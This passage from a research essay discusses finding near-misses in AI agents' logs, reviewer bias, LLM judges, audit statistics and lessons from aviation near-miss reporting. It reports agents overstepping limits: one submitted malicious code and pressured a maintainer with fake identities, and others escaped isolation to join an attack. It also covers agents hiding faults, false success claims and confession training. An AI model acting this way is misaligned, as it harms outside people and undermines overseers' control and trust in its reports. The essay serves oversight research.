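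The argument holds only if the date left no other trace, such as in a list of recent bookings that the agent had opened, and if a customer with an older booking would have written the same words. Changing what the customer writes is a different test. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) presents a method for estimating what would have happened if a user had worded a request differently under the same conditions. If the customer in the replay admitted to booking last week, the agent would already have the correct information, so the replay would no longer test whether it checks.

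Reruns are necessary to estimate how often the agent would cancel a booking without first looking it up. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent that skipped the lookup once might perform it next time. The rerun has to start before the agent decides whether to look up the booking, because starting just before the cancellation would leave out most of that decision.

One of the airline tasks already includes a customer who gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues report that agents without a guard handled this task correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with the cancellation check succeeded all 16 times. This is a single task with older models, but in it the agents without a guard usually trusted the customer.

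### Restoring the saved state

Before changing anything, the developer should confirm that the restored copy matches the original. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each result is identical to the one in the log. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also runs the agent five times with the original action, because a restarted agent may behave differently even if nothing has changed. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the rate with the original one.

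Canale and Soulis start from failures and look for an action that would have prevented them. For a near-miss, the developer would start from a success and change the facts instead. Comparison runs with the true booking date would still help show how often the agent skips the lookup in the original situation.

The customer in a test must be able to respond to what the agent says. In *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, a simulated customer gives new replies after each restart and never reuses the recorded ones. With recorded replies, an agent that asked for proof of the booking date might receive the answer to a different question. Driving replays have the same problem when the recorded road users can't react to the car.

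Some things are difficult or impossible to restore. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering agents after a crash during training, saves files and running programs but can't recover changes to outside systems, so it blocks them. The booking agent would therefore need stand-ins for the bank and the email service. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, doesn't save running programs or open tool sessions. The agents' randomness could also reverse the result of comparing a single pair of runs, so the researchers repeated the unstable cases.

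### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose the developer reruns the conversation 20 times with a false claim, and the agent checks the booking every time. If the true chance of a wrongful cancellation is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent reruns is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

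For 20 reruns, *p* is about 14%, so even after 20 clean reruns, the agent might cancel wrongly in one out of seven such conversations. Five clean reruns would rule out only rates above 45%. Canale and Soulis also use five, which is reasonable for comparing averages over many failures but too few to label a single event. It takes 59 clean reruns to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

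Estimates are also rough if the agent does make mistakes. Twelve wrongful cancellations in 20 reruns give an estimated rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A soft label based on so few reruns should reflect this uncertainty.

To turn this rate into a probability of harm, the developer also needs to know how often customers make false claims. If 2% of customers who say they booked today are wrong, and the agent cancels 60% of those bookings without checking, about 1.2% of such requests end in a wrongful cancellation. The developer could estimate the 2% by comparing past claims with booking records. It might rise, because customers who discover that the agent doesn't check have a reason to lie.

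Repeating one conversation hundreds of times tests only one customer's wording. If the developer wants to know how the agent handles cancellations in general, it's better to spread the reruns over many conversations in which the agent skipped the same lookup. Each rerun can stop as soon as the agent opens the reservation or cancels it.

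## How reliable are people who review close calls after the event?

Measured margins, replays and searches for skipped lookups produce lists of possible near-misses, and someone still has to decide which of them were dangerous. The people who do this usually know that the event ended well. Experiments suggest that this knowledge changes how they judge what came before, even when they try to ignore it. A review that guards against the problem could have five steps:

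1. Select the events. Mix the flagged candidates with ordinary segments and, if there are any, with the lead-up to real crashes.
2. Hide the outcome by cutting each recording at the moment of decision.
3. Show only what the agent observed and what it could have looked up.
4. Ask at least two people to label each event separately, using a written rubric.
5. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels.

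The mixing in the first step matters because cutting the recording hides nothing if reviewers know that every event in the pile ended harmlessly.

In the braking scene, where the car responds late and stops 1.9 m short, the recording would end when the brakes come on with 18 m left. Reviewers might use the rubric to judge whether a further delay of 0.2 s would have caused a collision, which is easier to answer consistently than "was this dangerous?"

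Cutting the recording also removes evidence. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the system disengaged, so a clip that ended at the takeover would leave that point out. To keep that evidence, reviewers can label the cut clip first, then watch the rest and label the recovery separately, without changing the first label.

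The third step depends on whether reviewers are judging the agent's decision or the danger. Suppose an agent cancelled a booking on the customer's word without looking up the booking date. Reviewers judging that decision shouldn't see the date, but they should see that the agent could have looked it up. Reviewers judging the danger need the facts that the agent missed. Wang and Zhou's reviewers found 323 cases in which a car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals, so someone who saw only the signals might have found nothing wrong.

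### What knowing the ending does to judgement

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it happened. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Because a close call ends without harm, the first bias can lead a reviewer to underestimate the danger, and the second can lead them to approve of the conduct.

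*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated an outcome as fact. Each group read a different outcome, so three of them read a false one. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome thought it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

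In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and then answered as they thought they would have without it. The average shift was still 9.2 points, so asking reviewers to ignore the outcome would probably achieve little. The ending also affected which facts seemed relevant. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Knowing the outcome can therefore bias a reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict.

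Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and repeated the experiment closest to a reviewer's task, in which people try to ignore the ending.

Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a reviewer who saw only the start of the braking scene would put the chance of a collision at 20% (4 to 1 against). Learning that the car stopped in time would lower that estimate to 11% (8 to 1 against), and learning that it crashed would raise it to 33% (2 to 1 against). The shift after a safe stop may be smaller, because unlikely outcomes had the largest effect in the experiments and a safe stop was the more likely result.

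In five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles and how they turned out, then rated the thinking behind each decision or the competence of the person who made it. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome shouldn't have affected their ratings. They still gave higher ratings when the outcome was good. In the first study, nearly half of the participants rated a decision that succeeded above the same decision when it failed, even though they saw both versions. That study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

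Experts show the same bias in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each anaesthetist saw one version. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

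The patients in those cases all came to harm, and the same care looked worse when the harm was greater. In a near-miss, the good outcome instead makes poor conduct look sound. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, gave people an account of a space mission whose manager had made questionable decisions. When luck saved the mission, participants rated the manager about as highly as when it simply succeeded, and more highly than when it failed. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near-misses were more willing to take a risk. Reviewers who watch hundreds of harmless close calls may likewise come to regard them as normal, which is another reason to include the lead-up to some real crashes.

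### How much agreement is enough?

If two people label the same events separately, their agreement shows how much the labels depend on who gives them. When near-misses are rare, simple percentages are misleading, because two reviewers who answer "no" to almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of events on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

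Suppose two reviewers label 100 events as follows.

| | Second reviewer: near-miss | Second reviewer: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: near-miss | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First reviewer: not | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 events. By chance, both would say yes to about 3% (0.18 × 0.17) and no to about 68% (0.82 × 0.83), so the expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. Agreement is weaker on the events that matter most. At least one reviewer calls 25 events near-misses, but both do so for only 10 of them. With 100 events, kappa is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.72.

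Kappa depends on how common near-misses are in the sample. If the reviewers disagreed on the same 15 events but each labeled about half of all the events as near-misses, kappa would be 0.70. A team that tests its reviewers on a sample with many near-misses will probably get a higher kappa than it would on ordinary logs.

The 15 disputed events probably include many borderline cases, so discarding them would leave the agent with only the obvious ones. A third reviewer can break the tie, or the reviewers can discuss each case and improve the rubric where it was unclear. A developer might also store the share of reviewers who said yes, but that share measures how much people disagree rather than the probability of harm, since all three reviewers might agree that an event had a 10% chance of ending in a crash.

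Reviewers can agree on a label that is wrong. Two people who both know that the car stopped in time can agree that it was safe for that reason alone. A written convention can have the same effect, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. The labels they studied name the step at which a software agent's run went wrong. A rule that always picks the last step, whatever happened in the run, matched 67% to 96% of them. In most of the failed runs in their own collection, the agent had given up, and by convention the label then goes on the step where it stopped. When they replayed the actions on a fresh database, only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that had made success impossible. Reviewers who follow such a convention could therefore agree almost every time on a step that didn't cause the failure.

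### What recent reviews involved

Wang and Zhou used measurements to choose cases for people to review. They began with 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 m/s and applied nine indicators, any one of which was enough to select a case. Some had fixed limits, such as a time-to-collision below 2 s in the 5 s after the takeover, braking harder than 5 m/s², or a position more than 0.85 m from the centre of the lane. Four others selected roughly the most extreme 2% of cases, for example by how fast the driver turned the steering wheel. Such an indicator selects cases even from a log with no danger in it. Reviewers then labelled the traffic situation in 749 cases, 13% of the total.

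The researchers also checked their labels for a simpler question, the type of manoeuvre in each clip. Team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels and matched 79.4% of them (kappa 0.53). Nobody had recorded who labelled which clip, so some may have checked their own work, which would tend to raise the agreement. If people agree only this well on whether a driver was turning, changing lane or stopping at a light, they will probably struggle to agree on whether a close call was dangerous.

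Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reported much better agreement in *AGENTRX*, a study of software agents. They annotated 170 failed runs in two stages. First they marked every step where the agent went wrong, including errors it recovered from. Then they identified the earliest error it never recovered from and assigned that error to one of nine categories, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions for doubtful cases. Three people independently annotated 30 of the runs, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.89.

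The checklist probably helped, but the task was also easier than reviewing near-misses. The annotators knew that every run had failed and could look for the error that explained it. A near-miss has no failure to explain, so the reviewer first has to decide whether anything went wrong.

The first stage of their method is the more useful one for finding near-misses. Annotators marked 295 errors in 44 runs of one system, and at most 44 of those can have been decisive. The rest were errors the agent recovered from or consequences of the decisive one. Marking successful runs the same way would turn up recovered errors, and reviewers could then ask how close each one came to causing harm.

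Annotating the 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or 22 minutes each. At that speed, 10,000 runs would take about 3,700 hours, roughly two people's work for a year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed a smaller set of runs in full after finding that an agent had acted against real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing seven models on simulated hacking challenges in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. A security alert led staff to one run in which the agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across the run that set off the alert and nine others.

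In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent's conduct would have been just as bad if a less careful maintainer had accepted the code, so a reviewer should give it the same label either way. AISI acknowledges that several cases were narrow escapes that depended on people being vigilant. The maintainer was an outsider who did not oversee the agent, so the refusal would not produce an intervention label.

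It can also be hard to establish what an agent knew. In this case, AISI couldn't say with certainty when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Reviewers can use a log to see what the agent observed, but they should be more cautious about labels that depend on what it believed.

### Can a language model do the reading?

Because human review is slow, developers often ask a language model to judge whether a run went well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on false successes, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows that it hasn't. In a near-miss, the result is correct but the agent's conduct was poor. Both look like success to someone who reads only the agent's last message.

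Advani asked five language models to judge a sample of simulated customer-service runs, using five different prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, and including the full task specification didn't improve on that. Confident language such as "your refund has been processed" swayed the judges more than what had happened in the database. Removing the agent's closing message modestly improved the scores of four of the five judges, so hiding the ending may help language models as well as people.

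A simple detector that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge. This comparison slightly favors the detector. Advani's figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test sample, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. They made up about 7% of the detector's sample. At that rate, the judge's results suggest that it would find around 16%, still far below the detector's 72%.

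Half of the runs the detector flagged at that level were false alarms, and its score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani identified false successes by searching for phrases in the closing message, which might favour a detector that works on words, but a version that never saw the closing message did almost as well.

Language models can also label too many runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif used one to judge 660 runs, 64 of which were successful, and it called 99% of them failures. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.43. They recommend using automatic monitors to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

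These judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Neither study tested near-misses, which could be even harder to judge because the agent's confident closing message is true. Asking the judge a narrower question, such as whether the agent opened the reservation before cancelling it, would reduce the ending's influence on its answer.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

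Reviewing flagged events shows how many of the flags were wrong, but not how many near-misses the search failed to flag. To estimate that number, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the unflagged segments. If there are 10,000 of these and reviewers find 5 near-misses in a sample of 1,000, the rate is 0.5%, which implies about 45 more in the other 9,000. The 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, so there could be as few as 15 more or as many as 105.

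Suppose the reviewers had also confirmed 150 near-misses among the flagged events. Adding the 5 from the audit and the estimated 45 gives a total of 200, so the search found an estimated 75% of them, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 88%. A larger audit would reduce this uncertainty. Finding 20 near-misses in 4,000 segments would give the same rate of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.31% to 0.77%.

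If the audit found no near-misses in 1,000 segments, the calculation used for clean reruns would rule out only rates above 0.3%, so the other 9,000 segments could still contain 27.

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. When near-misses are this rare, a few false alarms can badly distort the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly marks one safe segment in 200 would produce about five false near-misses in an audit of 1,000, as many as the audit found. A second person should therefore check every segment marked as a near-miss without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. Reviewers can also overlook real near-misses. If they miss 30% of those they see, the 5 they found represent about 7, and the estimate for the other 9,000 segments rises from 45 to 64. Developers can measure both kinds of error by adding segments to the audit that they already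 know to be safe or dangerous.

The sample must be random, because reviewers who pick the segments that look interesting can't use what they find to estimate the total number of near-misses. Some segments can still be sampled more heavily than others. For example, a developer could check a random half of the segments that fell just outside the cut-off for a small safety margin and a random twentieth of the rest, then count each near-miss from the first group as two and each from the second as twenty. This usually finds more near-misses for the same effort, but a single near-miss found in the second group will change the estimated total a great deal.

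Unlike the voluntary reports that hospitals collect, an audit of this kind can find dangers that nobody noticed at the time. Developers can also use it to work out what share of each kind of danger the overseer catches.

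## What does aviation's record with near-misses suggest for overseeing agents?

Aviation has collected data on near-misses for half a century. Regulators and airlines ask people to report what went wrong, and they also scan flight recordings for dangers that nobody reported. Even so, a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, in an area where close encounters were common and controllers had asked for changes. Developers collecting near-misses from agents can learn from aviation's reporting methods and from its failure to act on the warnings.

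### Reports that the regulator can't use

The main channel for voluntary reports in the United States is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, anyone with a safety concern can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million since 1976.

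NASA got the job because it can't punish anyone. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the FAA asked it to act as a third party, since it was an independent research organisation with no power to enforce the rules. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a report is handled:

1. The reporter describes the event and fills in a strip with their name and contact details.
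2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise, analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

NASA doesn't let its analysts hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

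The reporter's protection from penalties is limited. The FAA can't use the report against them, but if it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and put the violation on record. It will then waive the fine or licence suspension only if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it didn't show that the person was unfit to hold a licence.
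- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

An airman can fail the first condition without breaking the rules deliberately. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction Not as Easy*, an article by the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which a judge found that an airman's violation was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver didn't apply.

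The reports can't be used to work out how often something happens. The FAA warns against using them to measure trends, because people differ in whether they know about the system, what they hope to gain from reporting and how serious an event seems to them. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become twice as common, or an article in a pilots' magazine may have reminded readers to file. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA doesn't verify the reports, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of them enter the database. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards that deserve a closer look. Counts of interventions on a learned agent can't be used to work out how often problems occur either.

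### Scanning flights that nobody reported

Flight-data monitoring can detect dangers that nobody noticed. An airliner's recorders store its speed, height and many other values throughout the flight. Afterwards, a program compares these values with set limits and flags any that fall outside them, such as too high a speed on approach. Searching a driving log for small safety margins works the same way, and choosing the limits raises the same problems.

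An exceedance shows that a flight went wrong at some point, but the cause may lie several minutes earlier. Janakiraman, a researcher at NASA, developed a way to trace these earlier signs in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). The training data say only whether each flight had a given kind of safety incident. From these labels, a neural network learns to assign a probability *p*ₜ to each moment *t*. In the usual form of multiple-instance learning, the probability for the whole flight is that of its most suspicious moment:

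P(incident) = max over *t* of *p*ₜ.

To predict incidents well, the network has to give high values to moments that are common in flights with incidents and rare in other flights. This turns one label for a whole flight into a label for every moment, which a developer needs when a near-miss lasts for many steps.

However, the method finds moments that are correlated with the incident, which may not be its causes. In the braking scene, a car responds late and stops 1.9 m short of a stationary vehicle. The hard braking might get a high value because cars mostly brake hard in dangerous situations. A developer would therefore have to check whether the flagged moments come before the danger or are part of the recovery.

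### Two questions that grade a close call

*The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations* (2010), by a group of airline safety specialists called ARMS, describes a quick way to grade events. A reviewer judges what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated into one, and how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. The reviewer then looks up the score for those two answers in a table.

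| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident.

We can try this on a report that a pilot sent to NASA in April 2024. While the crew were landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, their collision-warning system showed a helicopter about 300 ft below them and climbing slowly. The system gave an instruction to watch their rate of descent, which they adjusted before passing over the helicopter and landing. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and the controller hadn't mentioned it.

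The most credible accident is a midair collision, which is catastrophic. Two barriers, the controller's warning and the pilot's eyesight, had already failed, but the warning system worked and the crew had time to follow it. "Limited" seems a fair answer for the barriers, which gives a score of 102. A reviewer who trusts a single automatic warning less might answer "minimal", which gives 500.

If the same encounter had happened below 900 ft, the airliner's system wouldn't have told the pilots how to avoid a collision, although it could still have alerted them to nearby traffic. The helicopter would have been just as close, but the crew would have had one fewer barrier against a collision, so "minimal" would be the better answer. A score based on distance alone would be the same in both cases.

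A developer could ask the same questions about an agent's near-misses without building a simulator. The severity categories would need rewriting for software agents, because harms such as a wrongful refund don't involve injury. The scores rank events by urgency and aren't probabilities, so dividing them by 2,500 wouldn't give a valid soft label. It would be better to store the two answers and use later incidents to estimate how often each kind of event leads to harm. So far, the case for using these scores with learned agents rests on an analogy with aviation and hasn't been tested.

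### 15,214 encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was landing at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Six weeks later, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announced that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB investigates transport accidents independently of the FAA.

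The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), confirms the number, which counts events where an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile (1.85 km) horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other. There were 944,179 commercial flights in or out over this period, so such an event occurred on about 1.6% of them. Other sources gave very different counts.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Average per month |
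|---|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | Near-misses near the airport | 0 |
| Voluntary reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Less than 0.1 |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | 2013–2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 0.7 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports under an airline programme | 2020–2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1.5 |
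| Radar | 2021–2024 | Within 1,500 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically | 2.2 |
| Radar | 2021–2024 | Within one nautical mile and 400 ft | 390 |

The 15,214 events aren't all near-misses. They were counted from radar without regard to whether the pilots could see each other, and controllers near Washington routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. Many of the events were presumably planned passes that both crews understood. Only 85 met the narrower limits of 1,500 ft laterally and 200 ft vertically. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted, and that the term had no standard definition.

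Even so, those 39 months without a collision were weak evidence of safety. If collisions occur at a steady average rate, the earlier calculation for runs of clean trials rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one every 13 months. Including the longer accident-free record before 2021 would lower that limit, but only if traffic and procedures had stayed the same.

Another standard indicator made the airport look better than average. Collision-warning systems instructed pilots to take avoiding action on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But these systems give no such instructions below 900 ft, and the collision happened at about 278 ft. The indicator therefore couldn't register danger on the last part of the approach, where the helicopter route passed close to the jets. The systems do give lower-level alerts below that height, but about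 half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record them. A developer who monitors an agent with a single measure should check for situations in which that measure can't register danger.

### Why the close calls changed nothing

The NTSB attributed the collision first to the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and to its failure to review the route and the available data or to act on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to avoid each other by sight, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about errors in their altimeters. There was evidence of several of these problems long before the accident.

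The Army could have found one of them with flight-data monitoring. Helicopters on this stretch of the route had to stay below 200 ft. A helicopter at that height over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 ft below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. Radar data from the 13 months up to the collision show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch exceeded the limit at least once. The Army didn't monitor flight data for safety, because nobody had funded the programme that military policy required. Its pilots were also unlikely to report the problem. The accident crew's altimeter probably read about 100 ft too low, so they would have believed they were within the limit.

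Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system that scans radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 near the airport for human review. Reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. According to the NTSB, the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules allowed pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, so a dangerous encounter could still pass review. A developer who checks an agent's log only for policy violations could likewise overlook dangerous actions that broke no policy.

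Some controllers had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior management didn't explain why this never happened. The group also proposed marking danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used such markings only for traffic on the ground.

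In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told a Senate subcommittee that the problem had been a failure to act on data, rather than a lack of it. This is a fair description of the FAA, but other organisations lacked data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the radar-based counts of close encounters. Helicopter pilots often didn't know they had set off an airliner's warning system. When one helicopter operator learned it had been involved in such events, it changed its procedures.

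The case also looks clearer now than it would have in 2024. The NTSB doesn't compare the number of close encounters with the numbers at other airports, so we can't tell whether 390 a month would have stood out. But the controllers made their proposals before anyone knew the outcome, so criticism of the FAA for ignoring them isn't just hindsight.

Bedford testified that in March 2026 the FAA stopped controllers from relying on visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace. But a National Academies review in November 2026 found that some of the weaknesses persisted, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). One was an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements for helicopter routes, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported.

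### Keeping honest reports apart from penalties

Aviation's experience suggests that a developer who asks an agent to report its own mistakes shouldn't use those reports to punish it, because the agent may then learn to conceal what it did. Under the FAA's arrangement, the agency can still act on a violation using evidence from elsewhere. Likewise, a developer could still penalise dangerous behaviour found by searching the logs, without using the agent's reports in that decision.

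Evidence from aviation suggests that this works but doesn't prove it. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one specialist would speak to the NTSB's investigators only after she retired. Controllers at the airport nevertheless filed about 40 reports a year through a protected channel similar to NASA's. The NTSB found that Army crews, by contrast, felt free to raise concerns, yet pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. In research the NTSB cites, pilots' reasons for not reporting included the effort involved and the belief that nothing would change.

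OpenAI has tested a similar separation on a language model. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a fault, and it should learn to do so as long as that is easier than inventing a cover story that fools the grader.

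On average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so we can't interpret it without knowing how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, it hid or overlooked 11% of its faults, but if it misbehaved in 10%, that share rises to 44%.

The researchers also found that the model often confessed honestly before this training, and that the training improved its honesty only modestly. The results therefore support asking for a confession more strongly than they support the claim that separating the rewards makes models honest. Testing that claim would require training a second model whose confessions do lower the reward for the answer, and comparing the two.

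It's also unclear how well confessions would reveal near-misses. The tests covered faults such as inventing facts or cheating on a task, not lucky successes. A model can't confess to a fault it hasn't detected, just as the helicopter crew couldn't report an altitude error that their altimeter didn't show. An agent that cancels a booking on the customer's word may not detect that it broke the policy. A developer could instead ask a factual question, such as which records the agent opened before the cancellation, and check the answer against the log.

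### Who investigates, and who has to act

The NTSB could criticise the FAA because it was independent of the agency. AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI published a report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood published theirs. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

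This shows that independent investigation of agents is feasible, but one case doesn't show that it prevents later incidents. Outside researchers also lack the NTSB's legal powers, so they depend on the company for logs and access. Even the NTSB complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information it had agreed to provide. The Hugging Face attack was also an actual breach. A company is less likely to invite outsiders to investigate a near-miss, because nobody outside the company knows it occurred. Giving an independent body a random sample of logs, instead of only the cases the company selects, would help.

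An investigation is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. At Reagan National, the people who understood the pattern had no authority to move the route, and nobody with that authority had to answer the proposal to move it. An agent's developer could assign each recurring pattern to a named owner who has the authority to change the agent or its tools. The owner would have to decide by a set date and record the reasons for any decision to do nothing. If an agent keeps cancelling bookings without looking them up, for example, the owner should be able to build that check into the cancellation tool. This recommendation rests on an analogy with one well-documented aviation failure, and no experiment has compared teams that name owners with teams that don't.

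The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a close encounter, while the data still exist. For agents, this would mean telling the airline that its cancellation tool accepts forbidden calls, or telling another company that uses the same model. The evidence that notification helps is also thin, although the helicopter operator did change its procedures after it was told.

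### A pilot's reasons for reporting

The biggest difference between pilots and agents is why they report. A pilot may want to avoid a penalty, protect colleagues or avoid dying in a crash. The FAA can encourage or discourage reports, but these motives exist without it. With an agent, training shapes both how it behaves and whether it reports what it did. A change in training meant to make its answers more helpful could also make it less likely to mention problems.

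Pilots also differ from one another, so if one misses a hazard or decides not to report it, another may still do so. Thousands of copies of the same model are likely to share the same blind spots, which makes a lack of reports from them much weaker evidence that there is no hazard than a lack of reports from thousands of pilots.

An agent's reports are easier to check than a pilot's, however, because the developer usually has a complete log and can ask the agent about the same event many times. Suppose a search and human review have confirmed 150 near-misses, and the agent reported 90 of them (60%) when asked. If that rate drops to 30% after further training, the agent has become less willing or less able to report such events, so a fall in the number of its reports wouldn't mean it had become safer. Only a random audit would reveal dangers that both the search and the agent miss.

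## What does hospital near-miss reporting suggest for overseeing agents?

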